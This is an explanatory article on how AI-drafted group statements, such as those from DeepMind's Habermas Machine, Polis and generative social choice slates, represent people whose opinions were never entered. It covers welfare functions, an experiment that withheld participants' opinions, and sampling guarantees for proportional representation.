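# How AI-drafted group statements treat stakeholders whose views were never entered

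## How an AI system drafts a group statement and where a view can go missing

A group statement is a text that an AI system drafts to express what a group thinks or agrees on. Members write their opinions or vote on one another's remarks, and a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) turns this material into a paragraph or a short list of positions. So far researchers have tried this mostly in experiments on public policy. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest further uses in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, including party platforms, university governance, neighbourhood associations and international agreements.

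Mediators and drafting committees have always had to decide whose views to include in a group statement. Software makes drafting quick and cheap enough for much larger groups, so organisers could in principle leave fewer people out. They still leave some out, and the finished text seldom shows it. In one example from *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), three people gave their opinions on lowering speed limits, and the system produced a statement that opens "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." Someone who reads only that sentence cannot tell whether "we" means three people or a country. One of the three had wanted lower limits, citing pollution, fuel and road deaths. The statement kept some of that concern as a call to educate people about the effects of fast driving.

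An entered view is an opinion, vote or critique that the drafting system received as input. An absent stakeholder is someone the statement represents or affects but whose view nobody entered.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The best-documented drafting system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran it with 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom.

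A session takes about an hour and covers three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each group usually has five members, who never talk to each other. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, using between 10 and 200 words. The average was 65.

The opinions then go to the generator, the language model that writes candidate statements. Here it was a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, that the researchers had further trained on statements earlier participants rated highly. It takes the question and all the opinions and writes sixteen candidates.

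A smaller model, the preference predictor (called a reward model in the papers), scores the candidates. It takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts, as a number, how much that person would agree with the candidate. The researchers trained it on rankings by real participants. It scores every candidate for each member of the group, which gives a predicted ranking of all sixteen for each person.

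The software then runs a simulated election. It treats the predicted rankings as ballots and counts them by the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time according to how many people rank each above the other. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, a sensible precaution when one model writes all the drafts. The system repeats the whole cycle several times to produce several winners, which the participants then rank. This is the first time they rank anything themselves, and the software has already discarded fifteen drafts for every one they see.

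Each participant then writes a short critique of the group's favourite statement, again in private. The generator produces revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and that first winner. The group ranks the revised statements, then chooses between the best of them and the first winner. In the three main rounds of the experiment, participants preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time.

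In a separate comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, though the mediators were fellow participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals. The treatment of minorities within the group is more instructive for people outside it. Tessler and colleagues estimated from the wording how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the initial statements gave them almost exactly that weight, 0.29. In the revised statements, the weight rose to 0.36. The researchers suggest that the first draft leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors. If so, dissenters gain most at the critique step, and only group members can write critiques.

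An absent stakeholder also has no vote in the simulated election, because the preference predictor has no opinion of theirs to use. Their concern may still appear in a draft, since the generator's training text covers many points of view, but no step in the procedure checks for it. Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that the original system had no special mechanism to make the sixteen candidates diverse, other than a ban on exact repeats.

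Simpler methods give an outsider even less to examine. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that simply prompting a language model can also produce a group statement. When organisers use an explicit rule for combining preferences, they at least commit to some account of representation that other people can read and dispute.

### Polis and slates

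Polis, an open-source web platform that dates from 2012, works from votes instead of essays. Participants submit comments of under 140 characters, according to *Polis*, a description by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind the software. Other participants see these comments one at a time, in a partly random order, and click agree, disagree or pass. Civic technologists in Taiwan used Polis to deliberate on the regulation of Uber.

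*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes software that arranges votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment, recording agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Many cells stay empty because participants can stop voting whenever they like. The software fills each empty cell with the average of the votes other people cast on that comment. It then places the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and sorts them into two to five opinion groups.

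To find common ground, Polis estimates for each group the chance that a member agrees with a given comment, using the formula (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes), and multiplies the estimates together. If there are two groups, a comment with an estimate of 80% in each gets a score of 0.64, while one with 95% in the first and 40% in the second gets 0.38. A small group can therefore lower the score of a comment that a large group strongly supports. This protects only the groups that the software finds among the voters, so the likely objection of a community that never logged on does not lower a comment's score.

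*Habermolt* (2026) describes Polis as showing how a group disagrees and the Habermas Machine as condensing opinions into a single text. Between these designs is the one in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), which produces a slate, a short set of statements chosen to represent different parts of a population. In the pilot, the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion policy were turned into five statements. The method again uses one kind of request to a language model to write statements and another to predict how well a statement suits a person. But it aims to give each participant one statement that captures their whole viewpoint, so nobody has to settle for a compromise across the full group. Under certain conditions, a slate can also come with mathematical guarantees of representation. The clearest advantage for an absent stakeholder is that five statements offer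 more chances of a tolerable fit than one, although that depends on whether somebody with similar views took part.

### Why concern for the worst-off stops at the edge of the input

The forerunner of the Habermas Machine held no elections. Bakker and colleagues took the predicted agreement scores and combined them with a welfare function, a rule that turns the scores of several people into one score for the group. The candidate with the highest group score won. They used a family of functions from welfare economics:

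W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreement scores of the n people in the group. The number α, which is zero or more, sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean, the utilitarian choice. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores) replaces it. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. Bakker and colleagues call this limit Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

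The Rawlsian setting protects people whose views a statement might otherwise override, but only the n people in the formula, where n is the number of opinions that went into the draft. The preference predictor cannot produce a score for somebody without a written opinion, so that person has no u at any setting of α.

In a small example, five people, A to E, would score two statements on a seven-point scale of agreement. A, B and C would give statement X a 6, while D and E would give it a 2. All five would give statement Y a 5.

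| Views entered | Mean for X | Mean for Y | Minimum for X | Minimum for Y | Winner under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C only | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | X |
| All five | 4.4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Y |

In this example, the winner depends only on whose scores are entered, not on how much weight the function gives the least satisfied members. With only A, B and C entered, X wins under both the mean and the minimum. Even a designer who cared only about the least satisfied member would choose X, since the lowest score entered for it is 6. When D and E are added, Y wins under both rules. The same is true for every function in the family. Each function returns the shared score when all scores are equal, so X beats Y by 6 to 5 among A, B and C for any α. Among all five, no permitted α raises X's result above its mean of 4.4, so Y always wins.

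Real groups are messier, but the limited evidence from them points the same way. Bakker and colleagues tested statements chosen under the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum on human participants, and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the agreement of the most dissenting member. In the only statistically significant comparison, statements chosen by the mean unexpectedly scored better on the minimum than statements chosen by the minimum. Leaving people's opinions out of the input did lower their agreement with the result. The null result comes from small groups and one model, and larger or more divided groups might show a difference between the functions. Still, it gives little reason to expect the choice of function to make up for views missing from the input.

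The later switch to rankings complicates the example. As Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper, welfare functions rely on the assumption that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and a participant can exploit this by exaggerating. Rankings avoid the assumption by ignoring strength of feeling. With only two candidates, the Schulze method amounts to a majority vote, and A, B and C all rank X above Y, so X wins the first round by three to two even after D and E have entered their views. D and E would still be heard at the critique stage, and perhaps get a better revision.

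The example also understates the effect of leaving people out, because it holds the two statements fixed. In practice, the generator writes its candidate statements from the entered views, so without D's and E's views it might never have written Y.

### Five kinds of absence

A group statement can misrepresent people even when the system received their views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions and found that their summaries tend to under-represent minority stances. A better model or prompt might fix this. But a view can also be missing before the system starts drafting, which can happen in at least five ways.

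A member of the group may write an opinion that never reaches the generator. In the experiments by Bakker and colleagues, the session went on without the opinion of anyone who ran over the five-minute limit. The researchers also deliberately withheld up to two opinions when they collected training data, without telling the participants. These people are the easiest absent stakeholders to study because they are still in the session and can rate the statement written without their opinions. Researchers can measure the inclusion gap, which is the difference in agreement with the statement between people whose views they entered and people whose views they did not.

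On a platform like Polis, some participants' views are only partly recorded. Small and colleagues remove anyone who votes on fewer than seven comments from the analysis. If someone votes on seven comments out of 175, the software fills in the other 168 votes with other participants' averages, which pulls that person towards the middle of the map. To correct for this, it multiplies their position by the square root of the total number of comments divided by the number they voted on. In this example the multiplier is 5, so the person's place on the map depends on seven votes scaled up fivefold. Small and colleagues describe the cut-off of seven as "somewhat arbitrary" and leave better ways of handling missing votes to later work.

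Far more people are absent because nobody picked them. For a virtual citizens' assembly, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. All other residents were represented only by participants who resembled them. How well this works depends on how the organisers drew the sample and on whether people of the same age and region also hold similar opinions. The training data came from a larger pool of participants, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, that included few people over 65.

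Some people affected by the questions could not have been selected to take part. All the participants were adults, so 16- and 17-year-olds were excluded when groups discussed lowering the voting age to 16. Asylum seekers still abroad were also absent when the assembly considered whether Britain should make it easier for them to enter the country, though support rose from 39% to 51% over the deliberation. Ineligible people may therefore benefit from the process, but they depend on the participants' goodwill. Organisers decide who is eligible, and if they had admitted 16-year-olds, most people of that age would still have been absent, but only because they weren't drawn in the sample. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that harms to people who are not included should be taken into account, and democratic theorists disagree about what such people can claim.

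Finally, some beings cannot state a view under any rules of entry. The assembly debated climate policy, which will affect people not yet born. A statement on livestock farming affects animals, which are stakeholders only if the term covers more than persons. Their views will be missing unless someone else enters a view on their behalf. A dropped participant can at least read the finished statement and object to it, as can an unsampled resident or a 16-year-old with some effort, but future people cannot object in time to change the text, and animals cannot object at all.

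## What happened when participants' opinions were silently left out

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues measured an inclusion gap by asking people to rate group statements that the system had written without access to their opinions. They ran the test for another purpose and on small groups, but it is probably the most direct evidence on how well an AI-drafted statement suits people whose views the system never received.

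### The exclusion test

The data came from the system's main evaluation, in which 530 UK participants, in groups of five, wrote opinions on policy questions and then rated statements. The software wrote some of these statements from only three or four of the five opinions, and participants did not know this. Their instructions described the statements as based on "the combination of all participant opinions", so the excluded members had good reason to think their opinions had been included.

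Participants saw their own opinion above each statement and gave the statement two scores out of seven. One score measured agreement, from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 4 ("neutral") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The other measured the quality of the writing, regardless of what the participant thought of its position. Everyone rated every statement twice, and the researchers discarded people whose two sets of ratings were too inconsistent, about three in ten across all the evaluations.

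For each statement, Bakker and colleagues subtracted the excluded members' median agreement from the included members' median agreement. If three included people gave 6, 6 and 5 and two excluded people gave 5 and 4, the medians would be 6 and 4.5, and the gap 1.5. Across the statements from their main model, the gap in agreement averaged 0.47 points, with a confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.73. The gap in quality averaged 0.10, and its interval of −0.05 to 0.25 is compatible with no gap. The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (t = 2.94, p = 0.0036).

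A gap of 0.47 is about half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree". An average gap of that size could arise if all the excluded members agreed slightly less, or if about one in eight dropped four points, from "agree" to "disagree", while the rest didn't change. According to the paper's abstract, excluded people were "more likely to dissent", which suggests that some of them moved into disagreement, but the abstract gives no count.

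The harm also depends on how high the ratings were, but the paper gives only the difference between them. If the averages were 6.2 and 5.7, the excluded members would still be fairly content, but if they were 4.2 and 3.7, the excluded members would on the whole be rejecting a statement that the others mildly accepted. The first case fits the researchers' other remarks better, since they suspect their participants were similar enough to raise agreement generally.

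The paper also doesn't split the gap by how divisive the question was. In about half of the rounds, at least one member took the opposite side from the others, and in the rest everyone with a view leaned the same way. Leaving someone out presumably matters less when the whole group leans one way. If it made no difference in those rounds, the gap on divisive questions would have to be roughly 0.9 to produce the overall average of 0.47. The true figure for divisive questions is probably between 0.47 and 0.9.

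### General appeal and tailoring

Bakker and colleagues ran the test to rule out the possibility that participants liked the system's statements simply because they were moderate, sensible prose that most people would accept, whatever the group had written. In a separate comparison, participants preferred the best of three machine-written statements to the best opinion by another member of their group 65% of the time.

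Included and excluded members rate the same text, so the test can separate the text's general appeal from the effect of using a person's own opinion. If G is the agreement the text would get from anyone in the pool and T is the extra agreement that comes from using a person's own opinion, included members give G + T and excluded members give G, so the difference is T. This works if the two groups are otherwise alike, as they would be on average if the software picked the omitted opinions at random. The quality ratings also help, because if the excluded members had simply been harsher judges, they would probably have marked down the writing as well.

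The figure of 0.47 was a good result for the developers because it showed that the generator was using what people had written. But it also means that the statement suits the people left out less well than it suits the rest of their group, only because nobody passed on their opinions.

These two readings are in tension, because a generator that follows its input more closely will tend to please included members more and widen the gap between their agreement and that of excluded members. A generator that ignored its input would have no inclusion gap, but its statements couldn't be said to represent anyone. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if excluded people's agreement is high in absolute terms.

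The gap can also combine the excluded person's loss with a gain for the others. Suppose five people would each rate a statement 5.5 if all their opinions went in. With one opinion left out, the text no longer has to accommodate that person, so the other four might rate it 5.7 while the fifth rates it 5.2. The gap is then 0.5, of which 0.3 is the fifth person's loss and 0.2 is the others' gain. The published average does not separate the two.

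*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that participants' approval of the later Habermas Machine's statements cannot show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the model found a framing acceptable enough to everyone. The exclusion test partly answers this objection, at least for the earlier system, because approval there depended partly on whose opinions were entered. But a model can tailor a framing to five people who have never engaged with one another's reasons. An absent stakeholder might also accept a statement that leaves out their main concern because it is vague enough to be hard to object to.

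### From a dropped participant to an absent group

All the participants, including those whose opinions were left out, were UK users of a crowdsourcing site. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that this limited the diversity of their participants. When one member's opinion is left out of such a group, someone else has often written something similar.

A minority view is less likely to be left out entirely when two people hold it. If a group splits three to two and the software omits two opinions at random, it leaves out both dissenters only one time in ten, because only one of the ten possible pairs contains them both. If it omits one opinion, at least one dissenter's opinion always remains in the input. A lone dissenter in a group of five has a one in five chance of being left out when the software omits one opinion, and two in five when it omits two.

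When a participant is left out at random, someone who remains usually shares their view. But if a consultation on rents recruits no tenants, every tenant's opinion is missing. The gap of 0.47 mostly reflects the first, milder situation, and a wholly absent group with distinct interests would probably often fare worse.

That expectation is an inference, since the experiment included no such group and gives no estimate of the gap. The gap could even be smaller if the absent people agreed with those present.

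Excluded participants also thought about the question, wrote an opinion and believed the system had used it. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that people may endorse a group statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, even when it does not fully match their view. Excluded participants had that reason to rate the statement generously, but a tenant who learns that nobody consulted tenants does not. However, seeing their own opinion beside a statement that ignored it may have made participants stricter than a casual reader. People who are left out in practice seldom rate the statement, so their dissatisfaction goes unrecorded.

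Outsiders can judge a statement to be clear even when it suits the people it left out less well, so their ratings do not show whether anyone's opinion is missing. In the 2024 research, 155 people from outside the groups found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators. But in the exclusion test, quality ratings hardly changed when a person's opinion was missing.

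### How much an entered view counts

A participant can enter an opinion and still have no influence on the group statement. Bakker and colleagues print a randomly chosen example in which five people gave opinions on whether the government should subsidise house prices, a divisive question. The main model's statement consists of one new opening sentence followed by one participant's entire opinion, copied word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle." Another participant had opposed any subsidy, but the statement does not mention that objection.

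The copied opinion also contains a condition that would bar benefit claimants from subsidised housing. Claimants are absent stakeholders unless one of them was in the group. If the participant who wrote that opinion had run out of time, the statement would have been worded differently and might have had different conditions.

For a more systematic measure, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. For each question, they embedded a plain "yes" answer and a plain "no" answer, drew a line between the two, and placed every opinion and group statement along it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that a regression then predicts the winning statement's position as a weighted mix of the members' opinions. The weights add up to one, and the dissenters' combined weight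 is the minority's share of influence.

This method produced the minority weights of 0.29 before critiques and 0.36 after them. If the majority is at +1 on the line and the minority at −1, a weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.28. The critiques move the statement towards the minority, but it stays on the majority's side.

If the minority's weight before critiques still matches its share of the entered opinions when some are missing, the effect of leaving opinions out can be calculated. In a group of five that splits three to two, the two dissenters should together have a weight of 0.40. If one dissenter's opinion is left out, the other's is one of four entered, and the minority's weight falls to 0.25. If both are left out, the weight is zero, although the statement may still be issued in the name of all five.

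The positions of the statements support the same conclusion. Tessler and colleagues found that 96% of the statements fell within the range of the opinions entered, so a statement is unlikely to reach the position of someone whose view lies beyond the most extreme opinion entered.

However, a position on a yes-or-no line leaves out most of a person's reasons. It also correlates only moderately (0.64) with people's own ratings of their stance. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new combinations and framings that no mixture of the original opinions would capture.

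The explainer *habermas machine*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting. The winning statement proposed that the government encourage turnout by non-coercive means, an idea none of the participants had raised. The generator can supply a point that an absent person would have made, but only by luck. One participant had stopped taking part by the critique stage and still disagreed with the majority at the end. The revised statements changed only minor details. A single session proves little, but this one shows how a dissenter can miss the critique stage, where dissenters usually gain most.

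### Why changing the welfare function made no difference

Bakker and colleagues suggest that they found no clear difference between welfare functions because choosing statements by the mean already helped the strongest dissenters. Statements chosen this way had both a higher average rating and a higher lowest rating within the group than the baseline models' statements, so the different functions may have picked much the same statements.

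Two features of the system may have contributed. First, if all sixteen candidates ignore an objection, the winning statement will too, whichever function chooses it. Second, the minimum depends on a single predicted score, so one bad prediction can decide the winner, whereas errors partly cancel out in a mean. This could explain why statements chosen by the mean did better on the minimum than statements chosen by the minimum, though nobody has tested this explanation.

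The exclusion test compared different people's ratings of one statement, in points, while the welfare test counted how often one statement beat another. These measures aren't directly comparable, so the two experiments do not quite establish that the choice of input matters more than the choice of function.

The published gap was also measured only for the full system, so it can't show whether omission does more damage when the generator writes the candidate statements or when the software picks the winner. Tessler and colleagues attribute most of participants' high endorsement of the later Habermas Machine's statements to its simulated election. If selection matters as much when opinions are left out, absent people lose a good deal because the software predicts no votes for them.

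### Later experiments

The 2024 article on the Habermas Machine lists seven evaluation experiments, none of which withholds some members' opinions and compares those members' ratings with the others'. The closest is a test of the critique stage with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote a critique, then rated and ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Tessler and colleagues found that groups ranked that version's statements higher, even after allowing for length. Everyone had put in the same effort, so the result cannot come from people valuing a revision because they had worked for it.

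This supports the general finding that people agree less with a statement when the system has not received what they wrote. But the researchers withheld the whole group's critiques, so they could not measure an inclusion gap between included and excluded members.

No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats the original test. The 0.47 therefore rests on one model from 2022, which is far weaker than current ones. A better model might widen the gap by tailoring its statements more closely to the entered views, or narrow it by anticipating more of the missing objections.

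The effect of omitting an opinion also depends on how many opinions the model receives. In a group of five, each opinion is a fifth of the material, so losing one can change the text. In one test in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time. Omitting one of these at random would hardly alter the summary, so the inclusion gap for that person should be close to zero. Whether the text suits someone who did not take part then depends mainly on how many people with similar views did.

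## When statements built from a sample can represent a whole population

A random sample can miss a group altogether. If a group makes up a share p of a large population, the chance that a random sample of n people includes nobody from that group is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Group's share of the population | Chance that 5 people include none of them | Chance that 100 people include none | Chance that 200 people include none |
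|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 90% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 77% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 33% | almost zero | almost zero |

Habermas Machine groups usually have five people. Five people chosen at random would include nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population about 77% of the time, and nobody from a 20% group about a third of the time. A random sample of 100 would miss a 2% group about 13% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one member, organisers need 149 people for a 2% group and about 3,000 for a 0.1% group, or roughly 3/p, where p is the group's share of the population.

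A sample can also over- or underrepresent a group. If exactly 20% of a population holds some view, a random sample of 100 will include fewer than 20 people who hold it about 46% of the time. A guarantee based on a sample therefore has to allow for sampling error and specify how large a group must be before the statement has to represent it.

### Justified representation

Fish and colleagues took their rule for slates, justified representation, from research on committee elections. It applies to a slate of k statements for n people. If at least n/k people all approve of some statement, at least one of those people must approve of a statement on the slate. For a slate of five, the rule covers only groups that make up at least a fifth of the people.

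Justified representation allows lopsided slates. Suppose two people favour a new bypass and a third opposes it. A slate with one statement for the bypass and two against it satisfies the condition because everyone approves of at least one statement, even though the bypass's supporters are two-thirds of the group and get only one-third of the slate.

Fish and colleagues therefore proposed balanced justified representation. A set of statements satisfies it if people can be assigned to the statements, n/k to each (up to rounding), so that no group has a valid complaint. A group of at least n/k people has a valid complaint if, for some statement α and some rating θ, every member would rate α at θ or higher but rates their assigned statement below θ. In the bypass example, one supporter has to be assigned a statement against the bypass. Since n/k is 1, that person alone has a valid complaint.

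The statement α can be anything somebody could write, so a group can have a claim even if nobody proposed its position. But one satisfied member is enough to remove the claim, however the others feel. A group below the threshold, such as one of 19% on a slate of five statements, has no claim even if all its members took part. A 2% group would have a claim only on a slate of at least fifty statements, which few people would read.

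### Building a slate step by step

Fish and colleagues prove that their procedure, Process 1, always satisfies balanced justified representation if a language model answers two kinds of query perfectly. A discriminative query uses the preference predictor to get one person's rating of one statement. A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. This maximizes the least satisfied person's rating if r is the size of the set, and the most satisfied person's rating if r is 1.

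With 100 people and a slate of five statements, the process first requests the statement whose 20th-highest rating among all 100 people is greatest. It adds this statement to the slate, uses the preference predictor to find the 20 people who would rate it highest, and sets them aside as represented. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

The proof starts with any 20 people who would all rate some statement α at 5 or higher. All 20 are still waiting at the start of the round in which the process first sets one of them aside. In that round, α is available and its 20th-highest rating is at least 5, so the statement the generator returns must have a 20th-highest rating of at least 5 too. Anyone set aside in that round therefore rates their own statement at 5 or higher, so the 20 have no valid complaint.

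Real models make mistakes, and Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, calculate how much those mistakes weaken the protection groups receive. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by up to one point, and the generator finds statements with only 80% of the best possible support. On a slate of five statements, the smallest group that a modified process is sure to protect then rises from 20% to 25%, and all of a protected group's members may still be left up to two points below the rating they could have agreed on. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no process can guarantee a smaller shortfall when predictions are this inaccurate.

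Their version replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget, so the number of supporters a statement needs depends on its length. With 80 people and a budget of 160 words, a ten-word statement needs only five supporters. This helps small groups more than a slate of five long statements does, but the process still requires some text from every person it counts.

### How drafting from small subsets can fail

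Process 1 starts by giving the generator material from everybody. Prompts have a maximum length, so with a large population each prompt can include material from only some people. Fish and colleagues show that this can fail badly through an effect they call overshadowing.

Suppose that 100 people all approve of one popular statement, and that every set of 16 people also has a private statement that only they approve of. If the generator is given 16 people at a time, it may return their private statement every time, because all 16 approve of both. A slate of five private statements satisfies at most 80 people. At least 20 people then approve of nothing on the slate, although they all approve of the popular statement and are numerous enough to have a claim to one of the five.

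Their Theorem 5 applies when each prompt includes at most an eighth of the population. Suppose 10,000 people are to be represented by a slate of ten statements, so that a group of 1,000 has a claim to one. The people fall at random into five camps of about 2,000, and each camp has a statement that all its members like. Every set of 500 people, whatever their camps, also has private statements that only they like. A prompt with 1,250 people contains about 250 from each camp, so a camp's statement pleases about 250 of them, while a private statement can please 500, and the generator returns the private one. Ten private statements satisfy at most 5,000 people, which leaves at least 5,000 spread across the five camps. At least one camp therefore has 1,000 or more members who like nothing on the slate.

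A process could avoid this failure by making enough requests to hit on an unusual subset that contains many people from one camp. But the number of requests it might need grows exponentially with the number of people. For n people and a slate of k statements, the theorem's lower bound is (2/k) × e^(n/12k). With a slate of ten, that is about 830 requests for 1,000 people and about 3 × 10³⁵ for 10,000. Predicting more ratings doesn't help, because the camps' statements never come up for rating.

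Every person's view in this example may appear in some prompt, but the camps still lose because no prompt gives the generator enough of their members' views together. Something similar could happen to a minority spread thinly across many five-person sessions, though Fish and colleagues did not study that case. They consider their examples contrived, because real populations are very unlikely to have a separate private statement for every subset of people.

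### When a random sample is enough

Real opinions have more structure. If people's views on a tax lie along a line from low to high, a statement that attracts both ends will not repel the middle. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure from machine learning theory, quantifies this structure. Here it is the size, d, of the largest set of people in which every possible subset can be singled out, meaning that everyone in the subset rates some statement at or above a threshold and everyone else in the set rates it below. For views along a line, d is 2, not 3, because no statement singles out the outer two of three people.

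Fish and colleagues give an example in which opinions vary in three ways: socially conservative or liberal, fiscally conservative or liberal, and religious or secular. Each person and each statement is a point in a three-dimensional space, and people prefer statements close to their position. Those who rate a statement above a threshold lie inside a sphere around it. For some sets of four points, a sphere can enclose any subset and leave out the rest. This isn't possible for any set of five, so d is 4. In the example with 10,000 people and five camps, d is at least 500.

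Theorem 6 applies to Process 2, which shows the generator a fresh random sample of people in each round instead of everyone, whenever d is finite. If the sample is large enough, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of failure the organisers accept. The required sample size is of the order of k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ)). It does not depend on the size of the population, so a sample large enough for a city is also large enough for a country with the same structure of opinion.

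The factor k⁴ arises because the process has to estimate each statement's support to within 1/(4k²) of the true share, and estimating a share to within ε takes a sample proportional to 1/ε². The proof uses a sample of 16C × k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ)) people, where C is an unspecified constant. If C were 1, this would be about 86,000 people in each round for a slate of five in the three-dimensional example, with a 5% risk of failure. For the fifty statements that would give a 2% group a claim, k⁴ alone is 6.25 million. These sizes are sufficient but not necessary. Much smaller samples may work in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that a sample of 100 would.

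People outside the sample in Process 2 still have to provide data, so they are not absent stakeholders. After the generator writes a statement, the process searches everyone still waiting for the people who would rate it highest. This requires a predicted rating for every member of the population, based on that person's written opinion or other data. The theorem reduces what the generator must read, but not the number of people who must contribute.

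### Guarantees for people who gave no input

To represent people who contributed nothing, a process has to choose statements using only the sampled people's ratings, and the result has to hold for everyone else too. Kehne (2026) proves in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* that this is possible for justified representation when voters approve or reject candidates on a fixed list.

A simple version of the method repeatedly picks the candidate with the most support among sampled voters who do not yet approve of any winner. Suppose there are five places to fill, and each pick satisfies at least another sixth of the whole population. After five picks, at most a sixth is left, which is less than the fifth that a claim requires. If the picks stop earlier because no candidate would satisfy another fifth of the population, no group has a claim either. The sample can therefore misjudge a candidate's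 support by up to about 3.3 percentage points, the difference between a fifth and a sixth, without leaving any group with a claim.

Kehne proves that without that margin, no number of sampled ballots can guarantee a good result. The margin would vanish if every group larger than 1/(k+1) had a claim, instead of every group of at least 1/k. With the usual threshold, Kehne's best method needs on the order of k⁴ × log(m/δ) ballots, ignoring smaller factors, where m is the number of candidates. Some elections need at least on the order of k³ ballots. Tests on real ballots from city budget votes needed fewer than the worst case.

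A fixed list of statements is a serious limitation for absent stakeholders, because the method cannot help a group if nobody has written a statement its members would approve. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) remove part of this limitation in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*. They compare a slate chosen from the sampled people's responses with every response the whole population could have given, including those nobody collected. Their theorem includes two allowances for this comparison.

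One allowance raises the share of the population a group needs to claim a place. With ten places and an allowance of 3 percentage points, that share rises from 10% to 13%. For a 5% risk of failure, the theorem's formula then gives a sample of about 9,700 for a city of 100,000 people and about 16,000 for a world of 8 billion, so the required sample grows very slowly with population. The paper's worked example gives roughly 9,000 for the world, which does not match the formula.

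The other allowance concerns how well the slate has to suit the group, and it weakens the guarantee much more. Kraiczy and colleagues represent preferences and responses as directions in a shared space, and measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between them, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If a single response lies within some angle of every member of a group, the theorem guarantees at least one member a response on the slate within four times that angle. A group that could agree on a response at 10 degrees, a score of 0.98, is guaranteed only 40 degrees, or 0.77. For a group that could agree at 20 degrees, the guarantee is 80 degrees, and the score falls from 0.94 to 0.17. The theorem therefore gives useful protection only to groups whose members have very similar preferences.

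*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* offers a guarantee based on vetoes for a single group statement. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the available statements to it. The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no group can block. To find one, the method draws a large number of statements from a generator, then repeatedly picks a new voter at random and removes that voter's least favourite until one statement remains. With high probability, no group in the population can block the remaining statement, apart from a small allowance ε. The number of voters needed depends on ε and the accepted risk of failure, but not on the size of the population, and the method uses only those voters' preferences.

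With ε at 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula in the proof requires about 10,800 statements and nearly as many voters. At this setting, a group with less than 10% of the voters cannot block anything. Reducing ε to 0.02, so that groups slightly above 2% have some power, raises the number of statements to about 340,000. No human could pick a least favourite from thousands of texts, so in practice a preference predictor would have to do it. The proportion of "available" statements also depends on what the generator tends to write. If it rarely produces statements that an absent group would like, the group will struggle to name enough of them to block a bad one.

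All these results assume that organisers can draw people at random and obtain their views. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic because many people will not agree to participate.

### The abortion pilot

Fish and colleagues ran their abortion pilot in August 2024 for a revised version of their paper. They recruited the 100 US residents online and matched them to the country by gender and 2020 presidential vote, though the group was younger on average. The participants wrote at length about their views and rated five example statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered the generative and discriminative queries. All 100 people's material fit into one prompt, so the researchers used Process 1 and did not need to sample further.

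Three of the five resulting statements supported legal abortion as a woman's own decision. One said abortion should be illegal in most cases. The last opposed abortion as birth control but allowed it when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest.

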